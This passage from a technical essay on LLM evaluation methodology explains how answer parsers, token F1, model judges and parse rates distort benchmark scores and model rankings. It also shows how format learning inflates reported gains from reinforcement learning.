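Single choices also cannot explain the lowest scores. Gemma-4 had the highest rate of single choices, 33.0%, or about 306 questions (14% of all 2,189). It scored 9.5% with the original procedure and 78.3% with the audit's standard setup. If all of those single choices had been correct sets instead, Gemma-4 would have gained only 14 of the missing 69 points. The rest must have other causes, possibly including SecEval's limit of five output tokens.

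### Matching the items in a written list

Without lettered options, the evaluator also has to decide whether two differently worded items are the same. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) studies this with 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the films that won a certain award. Simple questions ask only for names, while complex ones also ask for details about each item, such as a year or a result.

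Their scoring has three steps:

1. A parser splits the response into its numbered items.
2. Software pairs each item with at most one item from the correct list, choosing the pairs that share the most words overall.
3. Each pair counts as correct or incorrect, and F1 is calculated from the correct pairs.

Pairing items one to one stops a model from earning credit twice by repeating an item.

The third step has two versions. One accepts a pair if its word-overlap score (an F1 over shared words) is above 0.5. The other uses a language model to judge whether the two items mean the same thing. Word overlap rejects the correct item "NE Patriots" because it shares only one word with "New England Patriots" and scores 0.40. It also accepts "New England Patriots, 2002, 2019" as a match for "New England Patriots, 2000, 2019", despite the wrong year, because the pair scores 0.80.

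Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared both versions with human labels for 3,313 items. The model judge matched the labels on 92.8% of items, and word overlap matched them on 89.3%. The pairing was right 99.7% of the time, so using word overlap to find the pairs did little harm.

The small difference in agreement can still change a conclusion. The table shows F1 scores (%) for Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended reasoning.

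| Setting | Simple, word overlap | Simple, judge | Complex, word overlap | Complex, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 41.5 | 43.0 | 39.0 | 22.4 |
| With reasoning | 40.6 | 46.2 | 35.6 | 25.7 |

Reasoning improved scores on both kinds of question when the judge graded the answers, but lowered them when word overlap was used. The two methods give roughly similar scores on simple lists, but word overlap gives much higher scores on complex ones, because an item can contain a wrong detail and still share most of its words with the correct item. The judge is more credible here. For the three models that people checked, the average F1 on complex questions was 18.5% by human labels and 16.0% by the judge.

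The parser can also cause errors before any matching begins. As printed, its search pattern requires a line break before each number, so a response that starts with "1." would lose its first item unless the code adds a line break. Facts outside the numbered list also earn no credit. In one example, a model lists three undefeated basketball teams and gives their final results in a sentence below the list, so all three results count as missing.

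About 15% of the questions require items in a particular order, and a stricter score for these questions compares items by position. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 on them fell from 55.5% to 43.1% when order counted. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that models often find the right items but put them in the wrong order. Some of the drop could also come from missing items. If a model leaves out the first of four items and gives the other three in the right order, every item is in the wrong position, so the stricter score is 0, although F1 would be 0.86 if order were ignored.

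### Counting shared words

Token F1 applies the formula for set F1 to words instead of options:

token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the correct answer)

A repeated word counts as many times as it appears in both texts. Before counting, the software normalises the text so that trivial differences do not matter, usually by changing capitals to lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the".

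Suppose the question is who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the correct answer is "Marie Curie".

| Response | Correct? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie. | Yes | 1.00 |
| Marie Curie won it for her discovery of radium and polonium. | Yes | 0.31 |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie | Yes | 0.50 |
| Pierre Curie | No | 0.50 |
| Definitely not Marie Curie | No | 0.67 |

The eleven-word sentence contains both words of the correct answer, so its recall is 1, but its precision is 2/11. "Pierre Curie" shares one of its two words with the correct answer and scores higher. The third response scores 0.50 because removing the hyphen joins "Skłodowska" and "Curie" into one word. Token F1 works reasonably well when every response is a short phrase, as with older systems that copied an answer from a passage. Language models often answer in sentences, so the score partly measures how brief they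 are.

Normalisation can also go wrong. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, added DROP to its leaderboard of open models. DROP is a reading test in which many answers are numbers. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, which the company's post *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* (2023) traced to two faults.

The first was in the normalisation, which split responses at spaces and hyphens, but not at line breaks, and then converted each number to a standard form. The correct answer 10 became "10.0". If a model wrote 10 and continued on a new line, the code treated the number and the next word as one piece and did not convert it. A later step separated them, leaving "10", which did not match "10.0", so the model got no credit for a correct answer.

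The second fault was that generation stopped at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.25 became 12. Better normalisation could have repaired the first fault in stored outputs, but recovering the missing decimals required generating new responses. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

Recent results also show how far F1 and a model judge can disagree on free-text answers. In *M3Exam*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about long conversations that included images and documents, and reported both F1 and judge scores for most types of question. The table shows results for four models on questions that require background knowledge of the user's field.

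| Model | F1 | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.619 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.548 | 0.136 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.239 | 0.608 |
| Grok-4 | 0.145 | 0.367 |

Among the nine leading models, Doubao ranks second by F1 but eighth by the judge, while Claude ranks sixth by F1 and second by the judge. If this F1 counts words shared with the reference answer, as is usual for free-text answers, Claude may be giving correct answers in long sentences and Doubao short answers with one important word wrong. The difference could also come from a flaw in the judge, such as a bias towards longer answers.

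Having people grade the same responses would show which score is more accurate. The human labels in *ListQA* agree more with the judge, but they cover short list items, where word overlap should work best. For longer answers, an evaluator who wants to use token F1 should ask models to reply with only the answer, and should also read some of the responses on which F1 and a judge disagree most.

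## What scoring conventions do to model comparisons

A scoring convention does little harm to a comparison if it affects every model equally. All-items accuracy is valid-only accuracy times the parse rate, so switching between the two does not change the order of two models with equal parse rates. Giving malformed outputs a random fallback label also preserves the order on average when parse rates are equal, because it adds the same expected amount to both models' all-items accuracy. Equal parse rates do not guarantee the same order under macro-F1, because one model's malformed outputs may be mostly on items from a rare class.

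Unequal parse rates can reverse the order. If model B has the higher valid-only accuracy, model A still has the higher all-items accuracy when:

(parse rate of A) / (parse rate of B) > (valid-only accuracy of B) / (valid-only accuracy of A)

In the earlier example with 100 items, the left side is 100/70, or 1.43, and the right side is 90/80, or 1.13, so model A leads when every item counts. Model B would have kept its lead with a parse rate above 88.9%. When models have similar valid-only accuracy, a small difference in parse rate can reverse their ranking. For example, a model with 90% valid-only accuracy and a 98.8% parse rate ranks below one with 89% and no malformed outputs.

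Two models with equal parse rates can still be ranked in the wrong order if the parser also credits stray letters. Their order is certain to be correct if the parser's net error (correct answers missed minus answers wrongly credited, as a share of all questions) differs between them by less than their true accuracies do.

### Rankings before and after a standardised re-run

Berriche and colleagues ranked their ten models on each cybersecurity benchmark, first with the original procedure and then with their standard setup. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight.

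The table's second column shows the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is negative when the order tends to reverse. The other columns separate two causes. For the third, the team applied the same regular expressions to the old and new responses, so only the responses changed. For the fourth, it kept the new responses and replaced the regular expressions with the model judge.

| Benchmark | Original and standard rankings | Only the responses change | Only the extraction changes |
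|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

On five of the eight benchmarks, the new responses changed the rankings more than the new extraction did. On AthenaBench, extraction hardly mattered. The re-run is therefore good evidence that rankings depend on the whole evaluation procedure, but only part of the change in rankings comes from scoring conventions.

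MMLU-CS had the largest reversal. With the original procedure, three models trained for cybersecurity took the top places: Primus-Nemotron (87%), RedSage-Qwen3 (81%) and Foundation-Sec (80%). With the standard setup, no specialised model was in the top five, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4 tied for first at 90%. The two rankings could lead a buyer to opposite conclusions about whether specialised training helps.

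The second ranking is not necessarily right. Some general models recovered a lot of lost credit, such as GPT-OSS, which rose from 36% to 86%, but Primus-Nemotron fell from 87% to 76%. Primus-Nemotron had also scored 87% with log-probabilities, which involve no parser, so its original score was probably not a parsing error. The new prompt format may have suited it less well. Berriche and colleagues describe their setup as a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct evaluator.

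To test whether the choice of questions could explain the changes, they drew 5,000 random samples of the questions, with replacement, and ranked the models on each. Each of the 35 moves of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. The test held the original ranking fixed, so it ignored noise in that ranking. It also could not determine the order of models with close scores. On SecBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.7%, 89.1% and 87.7%, with intervals extending more than two points either side of each score.

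The choice of judge seems to have had little effect on the ranking, even though GPT-5.4 graded its own responses. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the other nine models, its ranking correlated at 0.98 with GPT-5.4's, and GPT-5.4 came first in both. Other scoring choices are more disputable. In one task, models name the group behind a cyberattack. The standard setup gives no credit for naming a related group, but the original CTI-Bench rule does, which raised Qwen3.6's score from 32% to 62%. Either rule is defensible. All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity, and the audit did not test whether scoring choices affect rankings as much in other fields.

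### When shorter answers seem better

Comparing one model before and after a change can mislead even when the parser stays the same, because the change can affect how many answers the parser can read.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested whether clipped, "caveman" language makes models cheaper to run. In the baseline, eight models reasoned in full sentences within a 400-token limit. At the first level of compression, they had to leave out articles, conjunctions and prepositions, and the limit fell to 300 tokens. Both prompts required a last line beginning "Answer:", and unreadable responses counted as wrong.

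On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 71.9% with clipped answers, and its parse rate rose from 49% to 88%. The low parse rate meant that its baseline accuracy could not exceed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 92.7% on the same questions, but only 85.4% of its baseline responses could be parsed, and 94% of those were correct. Truncation at 400 tokens probably caused many of the parsing failures.

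Adeyemi and colleagues therefore report a gain from compression only if the baseline parse rate was at least 0.95. It was lower in 45 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and type of compression. The rule excludes large false gains like Gemma's, but small gains may still be false, since a parse rate of 0.95 leaves room for five points of newly readable answers. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 95.1% to 95.9% on GSM8K, and about 11 newly readable answers could explain that rise.

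The rule also covers only gains, although compression can also make outputs harder to read. When told to be brief, Kimi-K2.6 returned no visible text on at least 99% of items because its hidden reasoning used all the tokens, so Adeyemi and colleagues left it out of their averages. It would be safer to check the parse rate on both sides of a comparison and apply the same rule to gains and losses.

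### Gains from reinforcement learning

Training can change how a model formats its answers much more than a prompt does. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, the checker often looks for the final answer inside a LaTeX `\boxed{}` command, so a model can earn more reward by solving more problems or by boxing its answers more often.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in the 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven papers on training language models with reinforcement learning. They found that most of the papers understated how well the models did before training. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly measured baseline. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 28.8 points with rewards for correct answers, 21.4 with random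 rewards and 16.4 with rewards for format alone.

The paper's baseline was 49%, but the same model had scored 64.3% in a standardised evaluation. Measured from that higher score, the three gains would shrink to 13.5, 6.1 and 1.1 points.

This subtraction is too simple, because a better evaluation might also have raised the trained models' scores. Only running both versions through the same procedure would show how much the training helped. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that some official baselines used worked examples in the prompt, which the trained models may not have had. They reply that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that prompt formatting can shift Qwen-Math's starting score substantially, which also makes baselines for these models hard to establish. The essay makes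 a good case that the papers had not measured their gains properly, but it does not prove that the gains were zero.

The higher baseline came from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), who tested recent models with the same software and hardware in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They found that reinforcement learning brought little or no significant improvement to models already trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math gained more, though they often still scored below versions trained to follow instructions. Format was only one source of error, because a model's score on small tests such as AIME 2024 could also vary between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points.

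Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of format directly by re-scoring stored outputs. The study compared released models with the base models they came from, using extractors copied from public code. It then scored the same outputs with a "fixed extractor", which accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. The difference is the format gain:

format gain = gain with the public extractor − gain with the fixed extractor

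The table shows the result for Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test. The model's training had been in mathematics.

| Extractor | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|
| Reads only the box | 30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's, which also reads letters in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals', which looks for an "Answer:" line | −1.8 |

The format gain for the box-only extractor is 20.8 points. Even the remaining 9.8 points are probably an overestimate, because the fixed extractor missed some of the base model's answers that Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found.

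Across 46 comparisons on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain from training was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. By this measure, 82% of the gain came from format. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses. Among outputs whose answer the fixed extractor could read, 27% contained a box before training and 58% did afterwards.

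The 82% figure comes from four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, all from related releases. For a pair with 32 billion parameters, the format share was only 2%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests that the extractors' developers had not used them for, so 82% is not an estimate for any published gain. On mathematics tests, both versions already boxed nearly all the answers that the fixed extractor could read, and the format gain for the box-only extractors was close to zero.

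Some researchers who report gains have checked for format effects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), rewarding format alone improved MATH-500 results by about 29%. Accuracy also closely tracked the number of boxed answers. But on MATH-500 and two other tests, scores kept rising after the use of boxes had levelled off, which format alone does not easily explain. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded a model for being confident in its answers and compared this with a reward for format alone, a useful control because both models could learn the format. The confidence reward generally did better, so format was probably not the whole effect.

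The length of training may matter too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) scored outputs both strictly, accepting only the trained format, and leniently. Short training mostly taught format. Another 2,000 steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that closer adherence to the format cannot explain. A separate test used 29 problems that a smaller model got right only after training. The untrained model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. Better answers can therefore mean that a model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

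The surprising gains from random rewards have possible explanations besides format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Other explanations involve the training method and the strength of the original model, and the question remains open.

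### What a confidence interval leaves out

Papers often report a confidence interval from a bootstrap, the kind of resampling used in the audit. The interval estimates how much a score would vary with other questions of the same kind. It does not account for the choice of parser, because the answers are not scored again for each sample. If the parser missed a correct answer, that answer counts as wrong in every sample that includes it.

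Adding questions narrows the interval around a score but doesn't remove the distortion caused by the scoring convention. On the 30,000 questions of RedSage-Bench, the audit's intervals extend about 0.4 points on either side of a score, but switching between exact match and prefix match moved Primus-Merged's score by almost 80 points. Lyu's estimate of the format share is 82%, with an interval of 77.4% to 87.2%, but the share was 56% on the comparisons scored with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor.

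Using the same parser for both models does not solve the problem, as the box-only extractor's 30.6-point gain shows. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the parser is wrong for each model.

In their comparison of direct access with chatbots, Wang and colleagues checked the software's readings by hand, using the lowest-scoring run for each combination of model, benchmark and access method. Their readings agreed with the software's on 98.7% of 1,280 items. But they mostly reviewed items that the software had marked wrong or could not read, and reviewing those items cannot reveal wrong answers that the software marked correct. Evaluators who lack time to check by hand can at least score the outputs with two reasonable parsers and report both results, each with an interval.

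### Splitting a gain into formatting and answers

If a paper gives parse rates and accuracies before and after a change, a reader can make a rough split of the gain:

change in all-items accuracy = (change in parse rate × mean valid-only accuracy) + (change in valid-only accuracy × mean parse rate)

Each mean is the average of the values before and after. For Gemma-4-E4B in the compression study, valid-only accuracy rose from 74.2% to 81.8%. By the formula, 30.2 points of the gain come from the higher parse rate and 5.2 from higher valid-only accuracy.

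*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) allows a similar estimate for reinforcement learning. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with a reward for format alone, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 61.7% to 70.1%, and the share of its responses in the right format rose from 87.3% to 96.3%. If that share is treated as a parse rate, better formatting accounts for about 6.5 of the 8.4 points gained in accuracy.

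Suppose a model takes the same 100-question test before and after training. Comparing accuracy on valid responses alone can mislead, because the two scores cover different questions. If more responses to hard questions become readable after training, they could lower the second score and hide an improvement. Comparing the results for each question shows more reliably whether the model improved.

| | Before | After | Change in points |
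|---|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | 70% | 95% | +25 |
| Valid-only accuracy | 70.0% | 72.6% | +2.6 |
| All-items accuracy | 49% | 69% | +20 |

Sorting the questions by whether the parser could read the response each time shows where the 20 points came from.

| Response readable | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both times | 68 | 48 | 52 | +4 |
| Only after training | 27 | 0 | 17 | +17 |
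| Only before training | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither time | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the 68 questions with two readable responses, the model gained four correct answers, which format cannot explain if the parser read both responses correctly. The other 16 points came from questions where readability changed. Some of those points may also reflect better answers, because the model could have been wrong on some of the 27 questions before training.

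To find out, someone has to read the 35 malformed outputs, 30 from before training and 5 from after. Suppose the parser missed a correct answer in 15 of the earlier outputs and 1 of the later ones. Then the model's true accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, so better answers account for 6 of the 20 points and better formatting accounts for the other 14.
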